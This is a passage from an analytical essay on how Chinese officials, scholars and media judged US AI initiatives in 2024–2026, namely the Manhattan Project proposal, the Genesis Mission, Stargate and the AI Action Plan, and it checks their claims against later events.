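His argument about what China does want was weaker. He relied largely on the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which aims for world-leading AI by 2030 and a domestic industry worth 1 trillion yuan. He read these goals as ordinary industrial ambitions. But the plan was seven years old and predated ChatGPT. In April 2023 the party's Politburo had called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a term that can mean AGI or merely general-purpose AI.

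A comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, which Lovely reprinted, summarised the impressions of Steve Hsu, who had recently met officials, investors and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing. Hsu found no Chinese Manhattan Project and little interest in an arms race. He described a "quiet confidence" that China could catch up a few years after any American breakthrough and make more money from it. This is a second-hand account of one person's trip, and it dates from before the Chinese company DeepSeek startled American investors in January 2025. But Hsu had long talked up Chinese science, so he had no obvious reason to play down its ambitions.

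By February 2025 the commission was defending its proposal with a more modest argument, one that did not depend on China having a crash programme. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that America had to be the first mover.

Later research partly supports both sides. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) found that China's top state-funded AI institutes were exploring routes to AGI other than large language models. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also name AGI as their goal. But Chan told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI across the economy (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). These findings are compatible. State money in China supports research towards AGI, but nobody has shown that the government was running the kind of race Helberg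 described.

Apparently no Chinese writer pointed out at the time that the commission's evidence was weak. China Daily did not mention Helberg's claim, and the CCID author opened by saying that AI would be a top priority for both countries over the next four years. The nearest thing to a denial in the Chinese press came ten months later, and it too was from an American source. Huanqiu Shibao translated a Wall Street Journal article, Chin and Huang (2025), under the title *美媒:中国对AI有着不同愿景,或许更明智*. According to the article, China seldom mentions AGI and concentrates on cheap, practical tools, such as models that advise farmers on crop rotation. The reporters suggested that this might be the wiser course.

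A flat denial would have been awkward for Chinese commentators. Their government wanted to lead the world in AI, and saying it was not trying to build the most powerful kind could have sounded like an admission of weakness. This is only a guess, and they may not have thought the commission worth arguing with.

### Reactions to the Genesis Mission

A year after the commission's report, Trump made the Manhattan Project comparison official. His executive order of 24 November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI, and called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", as quoted in Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*. This time Chinese commentators discussed the comparison directly, and they disagreed about it.

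Huanqiu Shibao's news report compared Genesis with the Apollo moon programme and did not mention the Manhattan Project. The comparison followed American officials and media, who had called Genesis the largest mobilisation of federal scientific resources since Apollo. The report also drew its criticism from American media. It quoted a Fortune article accusing the government of having "sold" the public to big technology companies, and relayed worries about electricity prices and the power grid.

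The most developed Chinese response was *America's Genesis Mission* (Li, 2025), written in English for the website China-US Focus. Li Yan heads the institute for technology and cyber security at CICIR, the think tank under the Ministry of State Security. Li accepted that it made sense for Washington to combine its data, laboratories and computing power, but rejected the Manhattan Project label for two main reasons.

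First, the bomb was a secret wartime project with one clear goal, while technology, talent and capital now move freely and no country can monopolise them. Second, the Manhattan Project solved specific problems of physics and engineering to achieve a single breakthrough, whereas AI advances through repeated improvements in data, algorithms and computing power, and becomes valuable as it spreads through society. Li cited China's progress under chip restrictions as proof that AI progress does not depend on computing power alone, and doubted that a central national platform could control the path of discovery. Li also expected trouble from research cuts, power shortages and difficulty getting agencies, universities and companies to share data.

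The CCID author presented concentrated resources as the Manhattan Project's lesson for AI, while Li wrote that this model does not fit the AI era, though they were discussing different programmes. Li's contrast with a single breakthrough applies well to Genesis, which is meant to help many sciences at once, but less well to the commission's proposal, which had a single target. Li's point about monopoly would still apply to that proposal if other countries could soon copy the result.

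An opinion piece in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post (SCMP 2025) also called the comparison misleading, but on the grounds that the American state had become too weak. It argued that Washington, which had owned the Manhattan Project in the 1940s, was now a "mere tenant" of the technology companies.

Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai took the opposite view. In *National Mobilization for the AI Era*, Xin, Yao and colleagues (2026) described Genesis as a nationwide mobilisation comparable to Apollo and the Manhattan Project, and said it could reshape technological competition. Like the CCID author, they treated the American programme as formidable and did not condemn it.

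The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026) presented a new Chinese network for AI-driven research as a rival to Genesis, but in August 2025, three months before Trump's order, Beijing had already called for AI to speed up scientific discovery. Qian Depei, who leads the network's expert panel, said its AI agents would connect tools, data and computing power scattered across different systems, much the same task that Li had described as daunting for the Americans.

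## How did Chinese commentators judge Stargate?

In January 2025, Chinese analysts saw Stargate as a serious attempt to widen America's lead in AI. By July, Chinese financial media were asking whether anyone would finish it. They were right that the original partnership was in trouble, but OpenAI and Oracle kept building, and by November 2026 their Texas campus was among the three largest AI data centres that outside researchers track. The commentators' stronger doubt was whether the investment would ever pay for itself, which is still unknown.

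### The first three days

Xinhua, the state news agency, reported the Stargate announcement without comment. Its *Trump announces $500b AI infrastructure investment in US* (2025), which China Daily's website carried on 22 January, lists the partners and the sums in five short paragraphs. It adds that an Emirati developer had promised $20 billion for American data centres earlier that month, but omits Trump's remark that China was a competitor.

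In Global Times' *US’ $500 billion AI infrastructure investment to intensify global competition* (2025), Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said one ultimate purpose of Stargate was to spread American AI abroad faster and gain "a monopolistic influence in global standard-setting". He thought Washington knew that China was catching up and intended to use the next three to five years to dominate the world market and widen the gap.

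Tian spoke of "Washington", although companies were funding Stargate. The article also groups Stargate with Trump's repeal of Biden's order on AI risks as a "series of moves" by the administration. This overstates the government's part in Stargate, but the administration itself used similar reasoning six months later, when the introduction to its AI Action Plan argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards.

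Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences expected Washington to keep trying to contain China while needing Chinese cooperation on AI governance, security and ethics. Both happened in 2026, when American officials threatened Chinese AI companies with sanctions and the two presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. It was a safe forecast, because it would have described the Biden years just as well.

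Other articles cited American sources to question whether the money existed. Ni (2025), in *松绑人工智能监管,面临多个现实挑战,特朗普公布5000亿美元AI投资计划*, a news report for Huanqiu Shibao, cited Bloomberg that SoftBank held only about 3.8 trillion yen (roughly $24 billion) in cash and equivalents. Ni also cited a precedent from CNN, the $10 billion Wisconsin factory with 13,000 jobs that Trump and the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn announced in 2017. Foxconn later cut its investment to $672 million and the jobs to fewer than 1,500.

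Elon Musk, then a close ally of Trump, wrote that Stargate's backers "don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Yan (2025) reported the claim and Sam Altman's denial on Huanqiu's website, in *马斯克公开质疑特朗普5000亿美元“星际之门”AI投资项目*.

In *Musk causes stir over AI project in US*, Heng and Shao (2025) gave China Daily's readers more background for judging Stargate, including that Musk owned a rival AI company and had sued OpenAI. They also repeated the Wall Street Journal's figures on the partners' finances: SoftBank had about $30 billion in cash, Oracle had about $11 billion and larger debts, and OpenAI had raised nearly $7 billion in October but was losing money.

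Those sums come to less than half of the first $100 billion. But cash in hand was a poor test of whether the partners could pay, because companies can also borrow or sell shares to build data centres, as Oracle later did.

Liu Liang of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, the only Chinese scholar in the China Daily article, said the two economies complemented each other, with America leading in basic research and China in applications. He suggested joint work on ethics and industry standards but did not discuss Stargate's finances. None of these articles mentions AGI, although Stargate's partners had called the project a critical step towards it.

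### Zhu Shuai after DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January, the day before the White House event, and American technology shares plunged a week later. On 5 February, Huanqiu Shibao published its first opinion column on Stargate since the plunge, *美国能否打开“星际之门”存在变数* (roughly, "It is uncertain whether America can open the 'Stargate'"). Zhu Shuai (2025) noted that DeepSeek had suddenly cooled discussion of the venture, but spent most of the column on the project's strengths. The newspaper identified him only as a "science and technology worker", so he speaks for no institution.

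Zhu wrote that the partners had experience in AI, investment and cloud computing, and that Trump was removing regulations for them. He expected demand for computing power to keep growing, and said OpenAI had repeatedly blamed late products on shortages of it. He cited a McKinsey report that said spending on mechanical and electrical systems for data centres could exceed $250 billion over five years. He also expected benefits for medicine, self-driving cars, finance and manufacturing.

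On the implications for China, he wrote that Washington wanted to keep the technology at home and would therefore probably tighten export controls on AI chips and software frameworks. He saw its final aim as leading in AI governance and technical standards and weakening its competitors' say in international rules. His reading was close to Tian Feng's but put more emphasis on the harm to rivals.

Zhu explained only at the end why Stargate might fail. He said that DeepSeek had shown no single country or company could decide how AI developed, and that Musk had questioned the funding. The point about DeepSeek does not support his conclusion, because a good, cheap Chinese model shows that others can compete, but not that Stargate would run out of money. Zhu did not argue that cheap models would force down the prices OpenAI could charge, which would have connected the two.

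His warning about export controls came true only for a time. In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, but in July it agreed to let sales resume. Neither decision was obviously connected to Stargate.

### Li Zheng's case

Three months later Huanqiu Shibao published a much more closely argued column. Li Zheng (2025), in *“星际之门”困局需合作才能解* ("Only cooperation can solve Stargate's predicament"), responded to news reports that investment was running far behind plan. Li Zheng was deputy director of the American studies institute at CICIR, the state security ministry's think tank. (He is not the CICIR scholar Li Yan, who later wrote about the Genesis Mission.)

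Li Zheng blamed Trump's tariffs for the delay. He argued that they added 5–15 percent to the cost of building data centres, but gave no source for these figures. The steel and aluminium tariffs had the largest effect, he said. Washington had exempted some semiconductors but not networking and cooling equipment.

He also thought uncertainty was a problem. Trump had postponed most of his "reciprocal" tariffs without giving them up, so nobody could predict interest rates, exchange rates or capital market sentiment. Companies found it hard to commit themselves, and their financing conditions were at risk.

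The tariffs also threatened Stargate's future income. Unlike the Manhattan Project, Stargate had to make a profit, and a project this large needed continuing sales to foreign as well as American customers. If other governments retaliated by targeting American technology and digital services, AI would be among the first sectors hurt.

Li Zheng concluded from this, more broadly, that a bigger investment in AI no longer guaranteed a technological lead or more output. Nuclear and space technology had clear goals and fairly clear technical routes, Li argued, so the country that spent most tended to pull ahead and stay there. But AI's technical route had changed several times in a few years, and DeepSeek had then found a cheaper way to get high performance.

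He recommended international cooperation as the remedy. He described Stargate as a product of "sovereign AI", the idea that each country can build its own complete AI industry and compete on that basis. He thought the project's troubles showed that a global division of labour was still the best way to control costs. OpenAI had already begun planning Stargate projects abroad. He saw this as a retreat towards ordinary international business, though he disliked the company's talk of "democratic AI".

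Some of this is oversimplified. The Manhattan Project pursued several methods of enriching uranium at once, and a plutonium bomb as well, because nobody knew which would work. Stargate was never a purely national venture, since two of its four funders were foreign. But the contrast over income is sound, and it points to a problem that Zhu and the January articles had missed. Even with $500 billion to spend, Stargate would not succeed if its customers never paid enough to cover that spending.

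### "Left unfinished?"

In July the Wall Street Journal reported that the venture had not closed any data-centre deals, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Closing Data Center Deals Without Stargate Partner SoftBank*. The partners had reduced their near-term plan to one small data centre by the end of the year. Chinese media repeated the story within about a day. The headline of GMT8 Press' *Is the $500 billion "Stargate" project going to be left unfinished?* (2025), an English version of a report credited to China's Securities Times, calls SoftBank a "sponsor" in inverted commas and says its partners were marginalising it.

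Huanqiu's finance desk (2025) reported on 22 July, in *千亿AI“星际之门”遇阻*, that SoftBank and OpenAI disagreed over important terms, especially where to build. Altman and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son had just restated their joint goal of 10 gigawatts, but the article says the industry mostly regarded this as public relations. OpenAI had also signed large contracts with Oracle and other operators without SoftBank. The article does not mention tariffs, so Li Zheng's explanation for the delay looks incomplete at best.

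Huanqiu also understated OpenAI's contract with Oracle, reporting it as more than $30 billion over three years. Two months later, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank said in a joint statement that the partnership between OpenAI and Oracle was worth more than $300 billion over five years. OpenAI announced the 4.5 gigawatts of extra capacity in that deal on 22 July, the same day Chinese outlets were asking whether Stargate had stalled.

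Part of the confusion came from the name. In January, Stargate was a new company with SoftBank in charge of its finances. But OpenAI also used the name for data centres it was building with other partners. Heise's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* notes that these "Stargate sites", including the one in Abilene, Texas, were going up outside the joint venture, without SoftBank. By September the companies were calling Stargate OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform". The Chinese reports were largely right about the January company, but they wrongly treated its troubles as those of the whole building programme.

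### What OpenAI and its partners built

The Abilene campus had an estimated 824 megawatts of computing capacity by 1 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, and had cost about $31.2 billion. Oracle had said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images and public filings, inferred from the pace of construction that the other two were now running. On 20 November Oracle said only that construction was close to completion.

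Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts Amazon's site for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, Colossus 2, owned by Musk's AI business, second, and Abilene third. About one in five of Epoch AI's estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the real order could be different. Still, the Abilene campus alone had cost three times as much as Foxconn had promised to spend in Wisconsin, so anyone who expected Stargate to fail as Foxconn's factory did was wrong.

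The sceptics were more accurate about how quickly Stargate would be built. The partners had promised in January 2025 to start deploying $100 billion immediately, but in April 2026 Abilene was still the only American site in operation. Workers had begun clearing land there by May 2024, before the project was announced. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted six other American sites, most of them due in late 2028. Together the seven sites had more than 9 gigawatts of planned capacity, enough for Epoch AI to call the full project "more than pure ambition".

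Even that assessment was slightly too favorable. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that five days later the group halved its estimate of what was running at Abilene, after an Oracle post implied that only two buildings were operating. The campus will also be smaller than Ellison suggested at the White House, where he spoke of ten buildings growing to 20. OpenAI gave up a planned expansion in March 2026, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site.

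SoftBank's own sites started slowly. In September 2025 the companies said that a data centre in Lordstown, Ohio, was on track to open in 2026. The following April, Epoch AI could see some cleared land there but no large-scale construction. (SoftBank's partner at Lordstown is, as it happens, Foxconn.)

The July 2025 reports of a quarrel between OpenAI and SoftBank were right, but the quarrel did not end their partnership. In August 2026, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a huge campus in Pike County, Ohio, which SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy will build and own. OpenAI (2026) expects the campus to have about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, with the first 800 megawatts in 2028, if the project gets its permits and financing and passes environmental reviews.

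Other American companies were building just as fast. The five largest data centres on Epoch AI's list of planned sites total about 9.1 gigawatts of computing capacity, and only one, in New Mexico, belongs to Stargate. In November 2026, Google committed $17 billion to a single new data centre in Wyoming. The companies would hardly have started so many projects if tariffs and uncertainty had made them unaffordable, as Li Zheng's argument implied.

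### Tariffs, power and lenders

Li Zheng may have estimated the cost of tariffs accurately, but that cost was too small to determine whether the project succeeded. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, an empty data-centre building with its power supply typically costs $9–11 billion per gigawatt. A rise of 5–15 percent would add between $450 million and $1.65 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's figures put Abilene's cost, including chips, at about $38 billion per gigawatt, so tariffs on the building alone would account for only about 1 to 4 percent of the total.

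OpenAI chose a far more expensive power supply, with its partners building their own power plants to avoid waiting years for a grid connection. The head of Crusoe, the developer at Abilene, put the company's costs at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, roughly double the usual price. The plan did not clearly save time either. Cleanview reports that Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment, and that later buildings fell behind schedule. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which draws on the grid, passed 1 gigawatt in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth of that.

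Hardly any of the Chinese commentary raised electricity as an obstacle. Zhu cited a forecast that AI would account for a growing share of data-centre power demand, but as a reason to build. The best warning appeared in a digest of foreign research by Peking University IISS, an international relations institute. It summarised a British think tank's paper of 29 January 2025, which argued that energy constrained China, America and Europe alike and that the United States would have to invest more than $1 trillion in its grid.

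The commentators also did not foresee voters' opposition to data centres. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress after campaigning for curbs on data-centre construction, and that voters approved dozens of local measures to limit AI infrastructure. Two days later OpenAI promised to pay for the electricity and grid upgrades its data centres need, and to stop using non-disclosure agreements with local officials. Lordstown had already banned further data centres. This opposition may yet stop more construction than tariffs did.

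Li Zheng was more accurate about financing. Oracle raised the money, but on demanding terms. In November 2026 it sold new shares for about $9.9 billion and borrowed about $10 billion at interest rates between 7 and 8.65 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). The company then said it had all the funding it needed for its contract with OpenAI.

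Li Zheng expected trade policy to unsettle Stargate's financiers, but by 2026 OpenAI's ability to pay seems to have been a bigger worry. The Pike County campus needed a guarantor, and Nvidia, which will supply the chips, is backing the credit for the first 4.25 gigawatts. Deutscher, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Nvidia also agreed to cover up to $105 billion of SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant appears.

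### What is still open

Whether Stargate will make money remains unknown. Oracle does not expect positive free cash flow (cash left over after investment) until the second half of its 2028 financial year, which begins in December 2027. OpenAI will start paying for the Pike County campus when the first capacity is ready, and plans to do so partly with investors' money. Analysts at Synergy Research Group, as summarised by ServerNews in July 2026, think gigawatt campuses are now routine to plan and build, but that Stargate needs patient investors because it will not pay back quickly. This evidence supports Li Zheng's point about income but does not show that the income will fall short.

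Stargate's foreign projects have so far shown no sign of the retaliation abroad that he forecast. Those in the United Arab Emirates and South Korea were going ahead in mid-2026. Others in Britain and Norway had faltered, but ServerNews does not connect either failure with tariffs. OpenAI did turn to international cooperation, as Li Zheng had recommended, but with American allies and partners. Liu Liang and Wang Peng had hoped for cooperation with China.

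Li Zheng's claim that scale would "not necessarily" guarantee a lead is harder to test because it is hedged, but later events have tended to support it. OpenAI announced the largest project, yet Anthropic had a gigawatt data centre first. Chinese companies also kept releasing models soon after the leading American ones.

But the companies did not conclude from DeepSeek that they needed less computing power. OpenAI said it needed the Pike County lease to train its most advanced models over the long term and to meet growing demand for its products. Its chief operating officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in 2026 that having secured computing power early gave the company "a real structural advantage" over Anthropic. Most of that capacity did not yet exist, and much of it is due in 2028, at the start of the three-to-five-year horizon that Tian Feng gave Washington for pulling ahead.

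## How did Chinese commentators judge the AI Action Plan?

Huanqiu Shibao reported on the AI Action Plan within hours, but nearly all the criticism in its reports came from Western sources. Chinese scholars gave their own views weeks or months later, arguing that Washington wanted to tie other countries to American technology and keep China permanently behind. The plan's wording supports much of this, and several Western analysts agreed. The scholars were less reliable on deregulation, and they ignored the plan's accusation that Chinese AI models carry Communist Party propaganda.

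### Western critics in Huanqiu Shibao

Ni Hao, who had covered Stargate for Huanqiu Shibao in January, wrote the paper's first report on the plan before its release. The report's headline was, roughly, "Is America unleashing another 'big move' when Stargate hasn't even opened?" Ni took the plan's likely contents from Time magazine, which expected more incentives than penalties, and took from the Associated Press the claim that the core ideas came from podcasts by Silicon Valley figures who had backed Trump's campaign.

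The second half of Ni's report lists American weaknesses. Ni cites the Wall Street Journal on Stargate's delays and Bloomberg on PJM, the largest US grid operator, which had no spare capacity left in the region with the most data centres. Hardly any Chinese commentator on Stargate had raised power shortages, and the paper's readers heard about them through Bloomberg. The report ends with a Foreign Affairs article, which argued that America's advantage in computing power was shrinking and that the United States could lose the overall contest if China made better use of AI in manufacturing, above all in robots.

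Li Ziyu wrote a second report for Huanqiu's website the same morning, after Trump had launched the plan. According to the headline, critics are attacking the plan as a "disguised gift" to big technology companies. The only critic named in the report is Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research group that opposes the concentration of power in those companies. She said tech billionaires had written the plan for their own benefit. Li Ziyu then repeated Ni's passages on Stargate and Foreign Affairs almost word for word, and left in a sentence saying that Trump was about to publish the plan.

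Li Ziyu expresses an opinion in only one remark, saying that the American news site Axios had "dragged China into it again" by reporting that the plan was meant to keep the United States ahead of China. Axios's report was accurate, however. Li Ziyu also writes that Trump promised to lead the world in AI "at any cost". *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient* (Pethokoukis, 2025) quotes the original English as "do whatever it takes", which is a little milder.

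Neither report quotes a Chinese official or expert. Both came out before Guo Jiakun gave the Foreign Ministry's reply that day, so the reporters had no official line to follow. Quoting foreigners was safe because it did not commit the newspaper to a position just before trade talks. Readers may also find an American attack on American policy more convincing than a Chinese one.

Huanqiu's quotations were real but one-sided. Defense One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts, in the race* (2025) quoted one advocate who called the plan "a critical component" of competing with China and another who called it a "Silicon Valley wishlist". The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) was one-sided in the opposite direction. It consists of praise, including from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

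Huanqiu's reporters also left out American critics who wanted tougher controls on China. TRT World's *What's Trump’s AI action plan* (2025) cited one of them, Rush Doshi, a former adviser to Biden on China, who questioned Trump's reversal on selling H20 chips to Chinese buyers. Such views would not have suited either article. Li Ziyu also didn't mention the plan's proposals on chip controls or its tests of Chinese models. Ni wrote too early to know these details, but Li Ziyu could have included them.

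### Commentary by Chinese writers

Commentaries on the plan from July 2025 in Xinhua, People's Daily or the Global Times are hard to find, though some may well exist. On 4 August, China Daily published a signed commentary, *Use AI for global prosperity, not for dominance*, in which Zhang (2025) complained that "some nations" wanted to turn AI into a weapon for geopolitical dominance and offered China's recent initiatives as a constructive alternative. Zhang was obviously referring to the United States, but the wording is nearly as indirect as Guo's.

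Other Chinese experts were blunter and saw the plan as a strategic effort to rally allies against Chinese AI, according to *US AI Action Plan sparks criticism from China over technological rivalry* in the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES.

When the Global Times returned to the subject in 2026, it quoted Chinese experts by name. In *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), Zhou Mi, of the Commerce Ministry's research academy, accused American politicians of a "technological hegemony mindset" after they threatened sanctions over distillation. The article took its news from CNBC and Reuters and its criticism from Zhou, whereas Huanqiu had taken both from foreign sources in July 2025. The difference probably reflects the usual practice of the English-language Global Times, because it had also quoted Chinese experts on Stargate.

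Two months later, the paper made a better argument in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), which reported on Chinese experts who rejected a "winner-takes-all" view of AI. Trump had just answered calls for a slowdown or tighter rules by saying that America was ahead of China and should stay there. The article replied that winning a race doesn't protect the winner from the dangers of AI. This is a real objection to using competition as a reason to neglect safety, but it is weaker against the claim that the leading country would be better placed to make AI safe.

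By 2026, Chinese writers were describing their country both as a leading AI power and as a developing country. Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), which first appeared in China Daily, calls China one of the world's leading AI powers, while in China Daily's *US urged to collaborate more in the field of AI* (2026), experts asked Washington to cooperate with "developing countries, including China".

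### Xiao Qian and the "tech right"

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS had criticised Cold War thinking in Huanqiu Shibao's June round table, but she was much calmer when writing in English three months later. *Behind America's New AI Policy* (Xiao, 2025), published on China-US Focus, argues that Trump had kept Biden's aims. Both presidents regarded AI as vital to security and the economy, and both wanted America to stay ahead.

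She thought the methods were new. Trump wanted to remove regulations, build data centres at "wartime speed" and use tariffs to bring chip-making back to the US. He also wanted American industry to adopt a "try first" attitude to AI, and the armed forces to use more of it.

Xiao attributed much of this to the "tech right", which she defined as conservative entrepreneurs and venture capitalists in Silicon Valley who favour free markets and light regulation and often oppose "woke culture". David Sacks was central to drafting the plan. Xiao also named Michael Kratsios as one of the technology leaders in government, and Peter Thiel and Elon Musk as influential outsiders. The plan's attack on regulation and diversity policies matched what the movement had long wanted.

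The Associated Press had traced the plan to much the same people, so Chinese commentators did not invent this claim. The public consultation beforehand drew over 10,000 comments, according to the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. A defender could cite that figure, but it doesn't show whose advice the drafters took, and Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were among those who commented.

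The tech right explains only part of the policy, though. A belief in free markets does not explain government-backed exports or the 100 percent tariff on imported chips that Xiao described. Rivalry with China explains both more easily, but Xiao does not mention China or discuss export controls in her article. She may have left them out for her foreign readers, or because she set out only to explain American domestic politics.

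Xiao also wrongly stated that Kratsios had been chief executive of Scale AI, where he was a managing director, and that Stargate had "immediately secured" $500 billion.

### Lu and Cai's three administrations

Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, and Cai Yue, a doctoral student there, took a longer view in a Chinese academic journal. Lu and Cai (2025), in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, compared Trump's two terms with Biden's. They submitted the paper two weeks before the AI Action Plan came out and revised it in September, which may be why the plan itself takes up little of it. The main points of their comparison are these:

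| | Trump, 2017–2021 | Biden, 2021–2025 | Trump, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | Global leadership, early standards and training | Safety, ethics and civil rights, with export controls to keep the lead | "America First", dominance of the world market and competition with China |
| Regulation | Fewer obstacles to AI | Rules for "responsible AI" | Deregulation, with some risk management |
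| Export controls | Protection of technology | Strict controls on chips and models | Tighter controls on China, with American industry expanding abroad |
| Partners | A new AI alliance | Shared rules with allies | Unilateral action and limited alliances built around American industry |

Lu and Cai called Trump's second-term approach "selective inheritance", meaning that he kept whatever made America more competitive and dropped what he saw as an obstacle. They said the new policy paid less attention to ethics, made sanctions systematic, rebuilt alliances and extended competition into more fields.

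Chinese commentators also noticed that the policy was less radical than the speeches. Vice President JD Vance had mocked excessive worry about safety, but new instructions from the White House budget office still required federal agencies to manage some AI risks.

Lu and Cai's boldest claim was that America's goal had changed from staying ahead to "locking in the gap". They argued that Washington was satisfied with a lead while China was a full generation behind, but wanted barriers that China could never cross once DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models came close. American officials used to speak of a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. Lu and Cai thought this had become a big yard with deep walls.

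Lu and Cai treated the April 2025 ban on the H20 chip as part of the blockade. When Washington let sales resume in return for about 15 percent of the revenue, they called it a tactical adjustment that would take market share from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Both readings are plausible, but if bans and sales both count as containment, it is hard to see what chip decision could count against the theory.

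The case for a sharp break with Biden is also weaker than it looks. Lu and Cai cited a "Buy American" procurement rule as evidence of Trump's economic nationalism, but the rule dates from February 2024, when Biden was president, so it is evidence of continuity. In *Winning the AI Race*, a Western study of the plan, Hine and Floridi (2025) also concluded that the plan continued an established American strategy.

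Lu and Cai still saw room for the two countries to work together. They argued that neither could alone contain a military AI system that escaped control, a flood of deepfakes or an AI attack on power grids, so both would benefit from at least minimal agreement. They proposed red lines for autonomous weapons, common methods for testing models, and a crisis hotline like those of the Cold War. They expected official cooperation to be extremely hard under Trump, so they put more hope in universities and companies. Harvard, Tsinghua and Microsoft Research had kept up academic cooperation through his first term.

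The commentators were too pessimistic about official talks. The US and Chinese presidents agreed on an AI dialogue in May 2026, and by July their governments were planning to meet in September. But a month after the agreement, People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) still accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry, so the atmosphere had not become much friendlier.

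### Exports that bind the buyer

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University (not the Cai who wrote with Lu) and Wang Yibo made the fullest Chinese case against the "full-stack" export packages in *从技术到权力* ("From technology to power", 2026). They argued that earlier presidents had treated AI as a tool, while Trump treated it as a form of both national power and his own personal power.

On their account, a country that buys the package gets technology, training and computing power, but must go on accepting American standards because chips and data centres are hard to replace once in use. It gradually loses its say over data rules and supply chains, and ends up helping to spread American rules to others. Another scholar, on a Fudan University website, said US policy had shifted from restricting China's access to technology towards competing over the global AI ecosystem.

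The plan's text, available in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), largely supports the Chinese commentators. It offers AI export packages to every country "willing to join America's AI alliance" and describes the aim as an "enduring global alliance". The drafters also wanted to stop rivals from making America's allies dependent on their technology, so they understood that selling technology creates dependence. *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025), by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the plan doesn't define the alliance. A government could not tell from the plan what it would be committing to by joining.

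Analysts in allied countries had the same worry. *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), from the British think tank Chatham House, compared the likely result to the dominance of Microsoft Office. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney noted that buyers would have to comply with tighter export controls and security requirements. Trisha Ray, one of the American experts in a collection by Brookie, Herr and colleagues, wrote that the plan offered international partners "all sticks, few carrots".

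The administration presented the exports as a service. Kratsios promised "secure" packages for "America's friends and allies", according to w.media's *Trump expands AI exports, fast-tracks data center buildout under new blueprint*. The plan argues that countries that can't get American AI will turn to America's rivals. The Diplomat (2025) predicted that policymakers in either American party would welcome the packages.

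Part of the plan also works against lock-in by encouraging American companies to release open-weight models, which buyers can run on their own machines. Chatham House saw this as an opportunity for countries such as Britain, although an open model does not reduce dependence on American chips. Lu and Cai contrasted China's open-source approach with America's closed one and did not mention the plan's support for open models. Mentioning it would have helped their argument that Chinese progress was changing American policy, because The Diplomat interpreted that support as a response to Chinese companies, especially DeepSeek.

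China also sells AI abroad. Lu and Cai wrote approvingly of Chinese cooperation on data centres with Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, and of cheap open models for developing countries. Buyers of Chinese data centres would presumably find them hard to replace too. The Chinese objection to the American packages is sound, but it applies to any country that sells AI infrastructure on this scale.

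Washington followed through in early 2026. In February, American officials announced a "Tech Corps" to help developing countries use American AI, and in March the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose export packages. Cai Cuihong and Wang noted that the alliance no longer depended on shared democratic values, and that any country could be a trusted partner if it adopted American technology and followed American export rules.

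### Export controls

The plan contains good evidence for Lu and Cai's claim that Washington wanted to lock in its lead. It refers to "denying our foreign adversaries access" to advanced computing power. It proposes new controls on components of chip-making machines, whereas existing controls mostly cover complete systems. Allies that sell China what America won't could face secondary tariffs or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

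Some of the plan's proposals were tentative. Officials were only to "explore" using location features in AI chips to check that the chips were not in countries of concern. Lu and Cai, however, described location checks as a condition that Washington had already attached to the H20 sales.

The plan justifies the controls by arguing that advanced computing makes new military capabilities possible. Supporters could add that the existing rules were widely evaded. Chatham House cited a Financial Times report that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced AI processors had reached China in the three months after Trump tightened controls. Stopping that trade would require enforcing the existing rules, but the plan goes further by proposing controls on components and putting pressure on allies.

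### Deregulation and safety

Xiao wrote that the plan would effectively penalise states with restrictive AI laws by cutting their federal funds. The AI Action Plan's wording was softer than that. It told agencies to consider a state's regulations when awarding AI funding, and to limit that funding if the regulations might make it less effective. It also said that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws.

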